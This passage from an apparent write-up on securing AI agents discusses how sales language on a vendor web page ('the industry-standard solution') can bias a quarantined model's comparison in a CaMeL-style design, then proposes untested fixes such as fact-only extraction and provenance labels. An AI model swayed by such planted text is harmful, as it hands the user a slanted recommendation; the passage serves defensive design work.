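These protections cover which actions the agent takes and where information goes, but not whether the information is balanced. In the accounting example, the plan might be to read both vendors' pages, compare the programs and report the better one. The second model reads "the industry-standard solution" on one page and favours that vendor's program. The software then delivers the slanted result to the manager, which breaks no policy because the manager is allowed to read it.

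The design could still help in two ways that nobody appears to have tested. First, the plan could limit the second model to extracting specific facts, such as a price or whether the program encrypts backups, and leave the comparison to a model that never sees the sales text. This would combine CaMeL's separation with Wang's structured fields. Second, the labels could show the manager that a favourable claim came from the vendor's own page, which a recommendation alone doesn't show.
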